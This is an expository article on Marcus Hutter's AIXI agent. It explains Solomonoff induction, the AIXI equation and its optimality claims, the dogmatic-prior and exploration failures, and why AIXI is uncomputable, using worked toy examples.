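# AIXI: its definition, its computational cost, and how it treats its reward, its senses and its own survival

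## Background: an agent that learns by weighing programs

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts out knowing only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. It considers every such program, gives short programs more weight than long ones, drops those that disagree with what it has seen, and takes the action it expects to bring the most reward on average over the rest. No computer can run AIXI, and it is of interest as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but acknowledges a significant gap between the theory and current practice.

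The learning half of AIXI's definition is much older than the acting half. Ray Solomonoff developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) traces the theory's central formula to 1960, while *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) takes Solomonoff's 1964 paper, "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference", as the starting point. Solomonoff's theory gives probabilities for what comes next but does not include actions, so Hutter combined it with decision theory, which identifies the best action when the probabilities are given. He did this in a 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and followed it with the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* in 2005 and another book, with co-authors, in 2024.

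### The loop of actions and percepts

At each time step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ to its environment and gets back a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

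A smaller example is a box with two buttons and a lamp, which starts unlit. The right button always gives a reward of 1 and leaves the lamp as it was. The left button switches the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, and gives a reward of 5 if the lamp was on before the press and 0 otherwise.

The *history* is the full record of actions and percepts so far. After two presses of the left button, it is left, (lamp on, 0), left, (lamp off, 5). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, such as "always press right" or "press left if the last observation was a lit lamp, otherwise press right". The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent counts. With a horizon of one step, the best first move is the right button, because it brings a reward of 1 and the left button brings 0. With a horizon of two steps, the best first move is the left button,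 because pressing left twice brings a total of 5 and pressing right twice brings only 2.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, makes the same point with chess. If the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that looks one move ahead will play terribly. Instead of using a sharp cut-off, an agent can also give rewards steadily less weight the later they arrive, which is called discounting.

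The policy depends on the whole history, not just the latest observation. Hutter has in mind an agent whose inputs are as rich as video images, and such an agent practically never meets the same situation twice. There is no obvious general way to decide which past situations count as the same, so the definition keeps the whole history.

The set-up also separates the agent from its environment. Hutter models them as two machines that share one tape for actions and one for percepts, while each has a work tape that the other cannot reach. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It fits a program that plays chess or Go, but not a robot in the real world, whose computer is part of the environment.

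If the agent knew the rules of its environment, it could find the best way to behave by search. With finitely many actions, percepts and steps, there are only finitely many ways to behave, and a program could in principle check them all. Hutter remarks that assuming a completely known environment trivialises the problem. Solomonoff's theory helps with the harder case, where the rules are unknown.

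### Programs and their lengths

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary computer that works on an endless tape. A head reads one symbol, writes one symbol, moves to a neighbouring cell and repeats, following a finite table of rules. Such a machine can apparently carry out any fixed procedure that a person could, a claim known as the Church-Turing thesis. An ordinary Turing machine does one job, but a *universal* Turing machine can do the job of any other, because it takes a coded description of the other machine as input and simulates it. That description is a program, a string of zeros and ones whose length is the number of bits in it. A desktop computer is a universal machine in this sense, apart from its limited memory.

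Program length gives a way to measure how simple something is. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists of a thousand 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, and a program that prints it has to contain more or less the entire number, some 3,300 bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal machine $U$:

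$$K(x) = \min_p \{\,\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

The value depends on the choice of $U$. A program for one universal machine also works on another if an interpreter goes in front of it, so switching machines changes the complexity of any string by at most the length of an interpreter. That length is the same for all strings, but it could be large.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method gives probabilities for the next bit of a sequence that arrives one bit at a time. It uses all programs for the universal machine and gives each one the weight $2^{-\text{length}}$, so every extra bit of length halves the weight. It then discards every program whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 0 next.

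The real list of programs is infinite, and nobody can complete the procedure. A toy list of six programs shows how it works. The programs' lengths are invented but in a plausible order. The data are the four bits 0101.

| What the program prints | Length in bits | Weight (in 256ths) | Agrees with 0101? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for ever | 4 | 16 | no, fails at the second bit |
| 1 for ever | 4 | 16 | no, fails at the first bit |
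| 01 over and over | 5 | 8 | yes |
| 011 over and over | 6 | 4 | no, fails at the third bit |
| 0101, then nothing more | 7 | 2 | yes |
| 0101, then 1 for ever | 8 | 1 | yes |

After the first 0, the program that prints only zeros has the most weight, 16 of the surviving 31 units. The second bit eliminates it. After all four bits, three programs remain, with a total weight of 11. The one that prints a 0 next has weight 8, so the probability of a 0 is 8/11, or about 73 per cent. The probability of a 1 is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The other 2/11 belongs to the program that has stopped printing.

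If the fifth bit is a 0, only the alternating program remains in the table. On a real universal machine, infinitely many other programs would always fit the bits seen so far, such as programs that alternate for exactly a thousand bits and then do something else. But such a program has to specify where it changes course, which usually takes extra bits.

In symbols, write $M(x)$ for the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string $x$:

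$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Here $x*$ stands for "anything that starts with $x$". The probability that bit $b$ comes next is then $M(xb)/M(x)$. The sum has to count each program only once, excluding copies with useless bits added to the end. Definitions differ in how they do this, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) notes that they share the key properties.

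One reason to weight programs by $2^{-\text{length}}$, rather than penalize length in some other way, is that this is the probability of getting the program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular five-bit program, for example, has a 1 in 32 chance of coming up. So $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal machine prints something starting with $x$ when each bit of its input is determined by a coin toss.

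Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same weights in another way. They assume that the world runs on some program of at most, say, 100 bits, and treat all strings of 100 bits as equally likely. A five-bit program that ignores whatever follows it appears at the front of $2^{95}$ of those strings, which is again one in 32. The preference for simplicity follows from treating all the strings alike, without being assumed separately, because a shorter program leaves more bits free to vary and so begins more of the strings.

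They regard this as a fundamental justification of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits. The method also follows Epicurus's principle of keeping every theory that fits, since every program that fits the data keeps a nonzero weight.

The justification is only as neutral as the machine, though. If a machine had "0101, then 1 for ever" built in as a three-bit instruction, that sequence's weight would rise from 1 to 32, and the forecast after 0101 would flip to a 1, with a probability of 76 per cent. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that every string, however complicated, is trivially simple on some universal machine. They set such machines aside as unnatural, but admit that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists.

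This weakness is tolerable in pure prediction. The predictor built on the rigged machine gets the fifth bit wrong, the program that caused the error drops out, and the forecasts recover. An agent that acts on its forecasts may not recover as easily.

Suppose some program generates the sequence, and the shortest such program has $K$ bits. At each step, the probability the method gives the correct next bit falls short of certainty by some amount. Rathmanner and Hutter show that these shortfalls, added up over the entire infinite sequence, come to at most $K \ln 2$, which is about 693 for a sequence whose shortest program has 1,000 bits. The predictions must therefore approach certainty, and they do so sooner for simple sequences. The bound limits the total shortfall but does not determine when the errors occur.

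Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences that involve chance. If the data come from any probability distribution that a program can compute, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

A weighted mixture of deterministic programs can handle chance because the weights act as probabilities. Similarly, someone who knows that one of two doors hides a cat and the other a dog, and who thinks there is a 60% chance that the cat is on the left, holds a probabilistic belief about two definite possibilities.

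One can also mix over random processes directly, giving each the weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of its shortest description. Rathmanner and Hutter report that both methods give the same $M$, up to a constant factor. A *universal prior* is a set of initial weights of this kind, spread over a very large class of possible environments and favouring those with short descriptions.

### Why the probabilities do not add up to one

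In the toy example, the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 added up to 9/11. The remaining 2/11 belonged to a program that printed 0101 and then stopped printing. The probabilities usually sum to less than 1, because some programs halt after a few bits and others compute forever without printing again. Some of the weight is missing even before the first bit arrives, because most random strings of bits are not useful programs.

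This problem can't be fixed by throwing out the silent programs along with the wrong ones, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time is stuck or just slow. Rathmanner and Hutter note that one cannot know at any given moment whether the output is complete or more is coming. A program that agrees with the data so far therefore stays on the list, regardless of what it will do next.

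The result is a *semimeasure*. This is a function $\nu$ that gives every finite string a number between 0 and 1, such that the empty string gets at most 1 and

$$\nu(x) \geq \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$$

for every string $x$. If both conditions hold with equality throughout, $\nu$ is an ordinary probability measure. In the example, the string 0101 has weight 11/256, while its two continuations have 8/256 and 1/256.

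Rescaling the probabilities at every step so that they add up to one would close the gap, turning 8/11 and 1/11 into 8/9 and 1/9. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also describes a version of $M$ that leaves out programs with finite output and is a proper measure except for a constant factor. Hutter calls the defect acceptable or correctable, and it does little harm in predicting bits. For an agent, however, some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

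### From strings to environments

Hutter turns the predictor into an agent by replacing programs that print a string with programs that alternately read an action from the agent and write a percept. Each of these programs is a candidate environment. The weights are the same as before, and a program still remains a candidate only if it would have produced exactly the percepts in the history, given the actions in the history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens the agent to an ideal scientist who begins with all possible environments and keeps narrowing them down.

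Unlike a passive predictor of bits, which takes the data as they come, an agent affects what it learns through its actions. In the example of the box with two buttons, after two presses of the left button, the true rule that the left button gives a reward of 5 when the lamp is on still fits what the agent has seen. So does the rule that the left button gives 5 on every second press in a row. More presses of the left button will never show which rule is right. Pressing left, then right, then left will, because the last press gives 5 under the first rule and nothing under the second.

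## The AIXI equation and the sense in which it is optimal

Hutter arrived at AIXI from an easier problem, in which the agent already knows the true probability $\mu$ of every percept, given any history and action. The optimal policy is then, by definition, the one with the highest expected total reward under $\mu$, and Hutter calls the agent that follows it AIμ. A learner doesn't know $\mu$, so AIXI replaces it with the weighted mixture of all candidate environments, written $\xi$ and pronounced "xi", which gives AIXI its name.

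### Reading the equation

Let $t$ be the current step and $m$ the last step whose reward the agent counts. AIXI's action is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\text{length}(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the far right outwards. The last sum is computed for one complete story, which consists of the actual history so far and one imagined continuation up to step $m$. It adds up the weights of all environment programs $q$ that would output exactly the story's percepts if given the story's actions. Every story begins with the actual history, so a program that does not reproduce the past percepts contributes to none of them, and the equation needs no separate rule for discarding it.

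The bracket in front of that sum is the total reward from now to the horizon in a given sequence of actions and percepts. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them.

The alternating sums and maxima deal with the fact that the future branches. For each possible last action $a_m$, the agent adds up weighted reward over all the percepts that might follow, and it keeps the action with the highest result. It then moves back one step, treats that result as the value of having got that far, and does the same for $a_{m-1}$. When it has worked its way back to the present, $\arg\max$ picks out the action that achieves the highest value. (If two actions tie, the definition allows either.)

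Each maximum sits inside the sum before it because the agent will have seen $e_t$ by the time it chooses $a_{t+1}$, so it can plan different actions for different values of $e_t$. Hutter also gives a second form of the equation, in which the agent compares whole policies by their weighted total reward and takes the first action of the best one. The two forms are equivalent because a policy is a plan that specifies an action for every possible sequence of percepts.

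The sums are not strictly averages, because the weights of the surviving programs do not add up to one. Dividing by the total weight would make them averages, but the total is the same for every action, so Hutter leaves the division out.

### A two-step example

Suppose two programs fit the history and the agent has two steps remaining. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". A 5-bit program does the reverse. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by the total gives 0.8 and 0.2.

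Either first action reveals which program is the true one, so the agent gets the second step right in every case:

| First action | True program | Weight | First reward | Second action | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 3-bit | 0.8 | 1 | left | 1 | 2 |
| left | 5-bit | 0.2 | 0 | right | 1 | 1 |
| right | 3-bit | 0.8 | 0 | left | 1 | 1 |
| right | 5-bit | 0.2 | 1 | right | 1 | 2 |

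Going left first is worth $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$, and going right first is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$, so AIXI goes left.

An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could do no better than "left, left", which is worth 1.6, so being able to react to the first reward adds 0.2. AIμ would know which program was the true one and would always collect 2, which is 0.2 more than AIXI's expected total without that knowledge.

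Suppose the agent goes left and gets 0. This rules out the 3-bit program, which predicted a reward of 1, and raises the 5-bit program's share from 0.2 to 1. The agent then goes right and collects its reward.

With a longer list of programs, several can remain after a surprise. Suppose the list also had an 8-bit program that gives 0 on the first step whatever the agent does, and from then on gives 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". This program also fits a first reward of 0, but it has an eighth of the 5-bit program's weight. After the surprise, the 5-bit program therefore has 8/9 of the weight and the 8-bit program has 1/9, so the agent still goes right. Evidence changes the relative weight of two programs only if they predicted it differently. The surprise therefore removes the 3-bit program but keeps the 8 to 1 ratio between the other two, which both predicted a first reward of 0.

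### What the optimality theorems compare

Hutter calls an agent universally optimal if no program can learn or solve problems significantly faster, counted in steps of interaction. The main claim of his early work on AIXI was that "we expect AIXI to be universally optimal", but the theorems about it prove less than that.

The *value* $V_\nu^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ is the reward it can expect in environment $\nu$ over its whole life, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is *Bayes optimal* if no other policy has a higher average value when each environment is weighted by its prior $w_\nu$. AIXI is Bayes optimal by definition, because its equation maximises this average, but only with respect to AIXI's own prior.

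*Pareto optimality* compares policies in each environment separately instead of averaging. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal because every environment has a positive weight, so a policy that did better than AIXI in one environment and no worse in the rest would have a higher weighted average, and AIXI already has the highest. Hutter regards Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement. He also reports a stronger "balanced" version, in which another policy's weighted gains over AIXI in some environments never exceed its weighted losses in others.

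In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored a policy by

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

where the sum runs over all the environments in the class. This is the quantity that AIXI maximises, so AIXI gets the highest score that any agent can get. It's the basis for calling AIXI the most intelligent agent possible, and Genewein and colleagues accordingly treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. But the measure and the agent share a formula. AIXI's top score tells us nothing beyond its Bayes optimality, and balanced Pareto optimality turns out to be the same property again under a third name.

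None of these results compares AIXI with AIμ, which is the comparison one would most like to have. Solomonoff's predictor does have such a guarantee, the bound on its total shortfall. Hutter shows with two examples that no agent can have a similar guarantee across all environments.

In the first example, there are two possible environments and two actions. In one environment, taking action 1 first leads to a reward of 1 for ever ("heaven"), and taking action 0 first leads to a reward of 0 for ever ("hell"). The other environment has the actions swapped. AIμ knows which environment it is in, so it goes to heaven. For an agent that doesn't know, whichever action it takes first leads to hell in one of the two environments.

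The second example has no traps, but the agent has to find a password. One action out of a large number gives a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. A 20-bit password has 1,048,576 possible values, and whatever order an agent tries them in, one of them comes last. If that one is correct, the agent fails more than a million times in an environment that can be described in roughly 20 bits. By comparison, the total shortfall of Solomonoff's predictor is at most about 14 for a sequence whose shortest program has 20 bits. The predictor does better because it sees the right answer after every guess, while the agent learns only that the password it tried was wrong.

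Hutter shows that for smaller classes of environments, if some single policy comes to do as well on average as AIμ throughout the class, then so does the Bayesian agent whose prior covers just that class. He lists bandit problems (rows of slot machines with unknown odds), repeated games and prediction problems among the classes where this works. These are mostly settings in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. The result doesn't apply to AIXI because the class of all computable environments includes heaven and hell.

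### Bad universal machines

The prior weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Hutter acknowledged this but called the dependence slight, and considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the definition. His view is reasonable for prediction, because a predictor that uses an odd machine makes extra errors but recovers from them.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe their results as "entirely negative". Their main construction, the *dogmatic prior*, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however poor, as long as the policy earns at least a little reward.

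The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and some policy $\pi$. It adds one environment, $\nu$, which behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the agent's first departure from $\pi$, $\nu$ switches to blank observations and a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

$$\xi' := \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every environment that had some weight in $\xi$ still has some in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is as much a universal mixture as $\xi$ was. Some universal machine produces it.

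Suppose an agent uses $\xi'$ and has followed $\pi$ so far. The environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ have predicted the same percepts, so the agent's observations have not changed their relative weights, which are still $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to $\nu$, where departing from $\pi$ leads to hell, and about 1 per cent to $\xi$, where things continue as usual. Departing therefore has an expected value below 0.01, even if $\xi$ would then give the maximum reward of 1 for ever. So AIXI keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

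The box with two buttons and a lamp shows how much reward an agent can lose this way. Pressing right gives 1 each time, and pressing left gives 5 on every second press. On a scale from 0 to 1, that averages 0.2 per step for pressing right and 0.5 for pressing left. Let $\pi$ be "always press right". An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for this policy presses right forever and gets less than half the reward it could. A single left press would light the lamp, which cannot happen in $\nu$, so the agent would rule out $\nu$ and no longer be held to $\pi$. But it never presses left, because it believes that doing so would almost certainly ruin it.

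Leike and Hutter give a more extreme example, in which a task pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent with a one-step horizon still succeeds at prediction, because it counts only the next reward and so the prospect of hell doesn't deter it from deviating from $\pi$.

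A second construction makes AIXI indifferent between its actions when it has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. The rigged machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a scrambling key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing them on. All keys have the same weight, so each action is as likely to arrive swapped as unswapped, and all actions have the same expected result. Every policy is then optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

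These constructions also undermine the intelligence measure. Leike and Hutter show that if one machine sets the measure and another sets AIXI's prior, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. They get this result by using a computable policy that earns almost nothing on average as the dogma. The measure can also be chosen to give AIXI a low score. For example, it could put 99.9 per cent of its weight on an environment in which the first action leads to heaven or hell. All policies that start with the right action would then score above 0.999, and all others below 0.001, whatever they do later. Anyone who knows AIXI's first action can make it the one that leads to hell. And for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

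In the class of all computable environments, AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine, but so is every other policy. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose a rival does at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in one. Then there is a history after which $\pi$ and the rival take different actions. Take an environment that produces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it doesn't. A program can compute this environment even when $\pi$ is uncomputable, because it has to store only a finite history and a single action. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy has such a "buddy" environment for each rival, in which it does better than that rival.

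Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

### Why AIXI may stop exploring

Part of this holds even without deliberately rigged machines, because an earlier result by Laurent Orseau, from 2010, applies to AIXI with any universal prior.

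Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI would at least come to act optimally on average over time in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts that Orseau proved this false by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The paper calls this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent strikes the right balance between exploring and using what it knows.

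The argument uses two buttons. The safe one gives a reward of 1/2 at each press. The risky one gives no reward, then withholds all reward for so long that the wait covers nearly all the weight the agent places on future reward. After the wait, the agent can choose between the buttons again. The later the agent presses the risky button, the smaller the fraction of that weight left after the wait.

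Suppose AIXI kept returning to the risky button forever. Its forecasts of what its own policy will earn become accurate in the long run, so it would eventually expect almost nothing from pressing that button. But the true environment fits everything the agent has seen, so that environment's share of the weight never falls below its initial value. If that value was 1/1000, the agent always expects at least 1/2000 from the safe button, which gives a reward of 1/2 in the true environment. The risky button's expected value eventually falls below 1/2000, and AIXI never presses it again.

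A second environment is identical to the first up to that point, but the risky button afterwards leads to a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI has the same history in both, so it presses the safe button here too. It gets 1/2 at each step for ever when it could have 1, and nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs. Leike and Hutter make the general point that AIXI learns to predict the value of what it does, but not in general the value of the alternatives.

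Some descriptions of AIXI therefore overstate its optimality. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, states that AIXI eventually acts as well as the optimal agent in every environment of its class, but later reports Orseau's result, which contradicts this.

Any agent that never acts at random shares some of AIXI's failure. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two standards of optimality. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time, which allows mistakes that become ever rarer.

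No deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. To be strongly optimal here, a policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never makes such a run, so it never discovers this reward and falls short of the optimum by at least 1/4. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites this figure as a limit that applies to AIXI and every other deterministic agent.

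An agent can meet the weak standard under some ways of discounting, including the usual one, in which each step counts a fixed fraction less than the one before. Lattimore and Hutter construct such an agent by adding bursts of exploration to something like AIXI. The bursts have to be long and frequent enough to detect changes in the environment, but rare enough that the agent doesn't lose too much reward. An agent that looks further and further ahead as it ages may be unable to meet both requirements.

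Other remedies use randomness. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failure. The agent draws one environment at random using its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Catt describes an agent, Inq, that explores at random and meets the strong standard, which is possible because the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* takes a random action with a small fixed probability at each step and meets a somewhat weaker version of the strong standard.

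It isn't obvious that AIXI should be more like these agents. Both standards compare an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent trapped in a hell with no exit counts as optimal because nothing it does can improve its situation. Leike and Hutter object that the weakly optimal agent BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous. Catt reports a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent ends up incapacitated, because an agent that tries everything will eventually try something that destroys it. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with traps, such agents often fell into the traps, and an agent that left exploration to a cautious mentor did better.

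### The defence that remains

The case for AIXI rests on Bayes optimality. Hutter had already suggested that AIXI could be regarded as optimal by construction, and compared it with the standard treatment of bandit problems. In that treatment, a statistician assumes a prior over the unknown odds of each slot machine, works out the strategy with the highest expected winnings, and calls it optimal without having to prove that it does well whatever the odds are. On this view, AIXI makes no mistake when it stops exploring, because the reward it expects to lose by exploring further is greater than the reward it expects to gain.

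This is a fair defence of how AIXI uses its prior, but it doesn't justify the prior itself. The agent that always presses the right button to avoid hell is also Bayes optimal. Distinguishing it from a sensible AIXI requires explaining what is wrong with that agent's universal machine.

Leike and Hutter think that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. The reason is clear for the indifferent agent's machine, which has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and has to be designed for one particular lifetime. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. An obvious test is to require that the suspect machine and an accepted reference machine can each imitate the other using a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine can pass this test. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain a description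 of the dogma, but a dogma such as "always press right" has a very short description. The test also presupposes a natural reference machine.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He proposed letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and seeing which machines came up most often in the long run. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the process never settles into a stable distribution.

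Someone who built an AIXI-like agent on an ordinary programming language might well never encounter a dogmatic prior. Both bad machines were deliberately designed, and it would be odd if a general-purpose language had a short program that punishes the agent forever for deviating from one arbitrary policy. This is a hunch, not a theorem. Another option is to keep the machine and give the agent a good initial history, which Catt mentions as a way around bad priors. Enough informative experience at the start can rule out many bad hypotheses before the agent has to act on them.

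Orseau's result would hold even if AIXI used a perfectly natural universal Turing machine. Its prior would no longer give undue weight to absurd dangers, but in some computable environments AIXI would still stop exploring for good and get only half the reward it could have.

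## Why AIXI cannot be computed and what bounded versions cost

To choose an action, AIXI must add up the weights of all the programs that fit the history and search through every sequence of actions and percepts that could follow. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), who built a practical agent in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, call the first task learning and the second planning. Learning cannot be completed in any finite time, while planning can, although the time it takes grows exponentially with the horizon.

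The number of sequences AIXI must consider grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. In the example of the box with two buttons and a lamp, each step has two possible actions, two states of the lamp and three possible rewards (0, 1 and 5), which makes 12 combinations. Ten steps give $12^{10}$ sequences, about 62 billion, and 20 steps give about $4 \times 10^{21}$. In noughts and crosses, each step has 9 actions, 19,683 arrangements of the board and, in the version that Veness and colleagues used, 5 rewards, so looking nine steps ahead means about $3 \times 10^{53}$ sequences. Someone who knew the rules could skip nearly all of these as impossible, but AIXI cannot skip any, because for each one there is some program that fits the history and would produce it.

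Planning can be hard even when the agent knows the environment's rules. Leike and Hutter cite a result for known environments whose state the agent only partly sees. In these environments, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems.

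### Estimates that never announce they are finished

A computer can approximate $M(x)$, the combined weight of the programs that print $x$, by running all programs in turns. It runs one step of program 1, then two steps each of programs 1 and 2, and so on. When a program prints $x$, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never decreases and it approaches $M(x)$, so $M$ is *lower semicomputable*.

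Nobody can tell how much weight is still to come, because a program that has produced no output may run forever or may just be slow. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

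A forecast is a ratio of two of these rising totals, so it can go up or down. In the earlier example with the data 0101, suppose the program that alternates for ever is the quickest to print its output. The first estimate for a 0 is then 8/8, or 100 per cent. It drops to 8/10 when the program that stops after 0101 has printed those digits, and to 8/11, or 73 per cent, when the last program has too. If an overlooked four-bit program later turned out to print 01010 as well, the estimate would jump to 89 per cent. Solomonoff's forecasts are *limit computable*, meaning that the estimates converge on the right answer, but there is no way to tell when they are close.

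Whether a program ever prints a 1 is limit-computable, because one can guess no and switch to yes if a 1 appears. Whether a program keeps printing forever is a harder question, and it is not limit-computable. The answer is yes only if the output eventually reaches every length, and no finite period of watching can confirm either a yes or a no. Answering such questions would take a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. Logicians rank problems by how many of these devices, stacked on top of each other, they require, and call the ranking the arithmetical hierarchy.

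Small changes to a definition can move it up the ranking. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that Solomonoff's probabilities remain limit computable when they are rescaled to add up to one. They do not remain limit computable when programs with finite output are left out, because that would require knowing which programs print forever.

### Where AIXI stands

Leike and Hutter prove that no version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine it uses. If a program could compute AIXI's action for every history, someone could use that program to build an environment that gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the agent first does something else.

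AIXI gets a reward of 0 forever in this environment. As in Orseau's argument with the safe and risky buttons, it comes to expect almost no reward from carrying on. But the environment is computable, so it keeps at least its initial share of the weight, say one in a billion, and it gives a reward of 1 from then on if the agent departs from what AIXI does. AIXI therefore expects at least a billionth from departing, which is eventually more than it expects from carrying on. AIXI would then depart from what AIXI does, which is a contradiction, so the assumed program cannot exist.

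(For one fixed, finite lifetime the best policy is a finite table, and some program does print it. Nobody has a method for finding out which. The theorem concerns a program that takes the lifetime as an input.)

Leike and Hutter find two things that push AIXI higher in the ranking of uncomputable problems. The first is ties between actions. Suppose that pressing left and pressing right have exactly the same value. A program that approximates the two values may find left ahead by 0.0001, then right, then left again, and may never settle on an action. Accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. A program that changes its choice only when another action's estimated value is higher by some fixed amount will stop changing once the estimates have converged.

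The other problem is that the original infinite-horizon definition counts only the rewards in histories that never end. To apply it, one has to know which candidate environments go on producing percepts for ever, and this is the harder sort of question. Leike and Hutter propose counting each reward when it arrives, whatever happens later. Their results then look like this:

| Agent | Exactly the best action | Within a fixed margin of the best |
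|---|---|---|
| AIμ, in a known computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | at most two levels above | at most one level above |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, counting every reward | at most one level above | limit computable |

The paper states in its summary that AIXI is not limit computable, but it proves this only for the original infinite-horizon definition on a specially chosen universal machine. In that case, even getting within a margin of the best is not limit computable. For the other exact versions, the paper gives an upper bound that is above limit computable but does not show that AIXI reaches it.

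The top row shows that AIXI is uncomputable because it has to learn its environment. When the environment is known and certain to continue, an ordinary program can find a nearly optimal action, though perhaps slowly.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to guide practical research, and they consider the nearly optimal version to meet this standard. Its margin of error can shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent ages. In a companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), they also give a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp. Unlike AIXI, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

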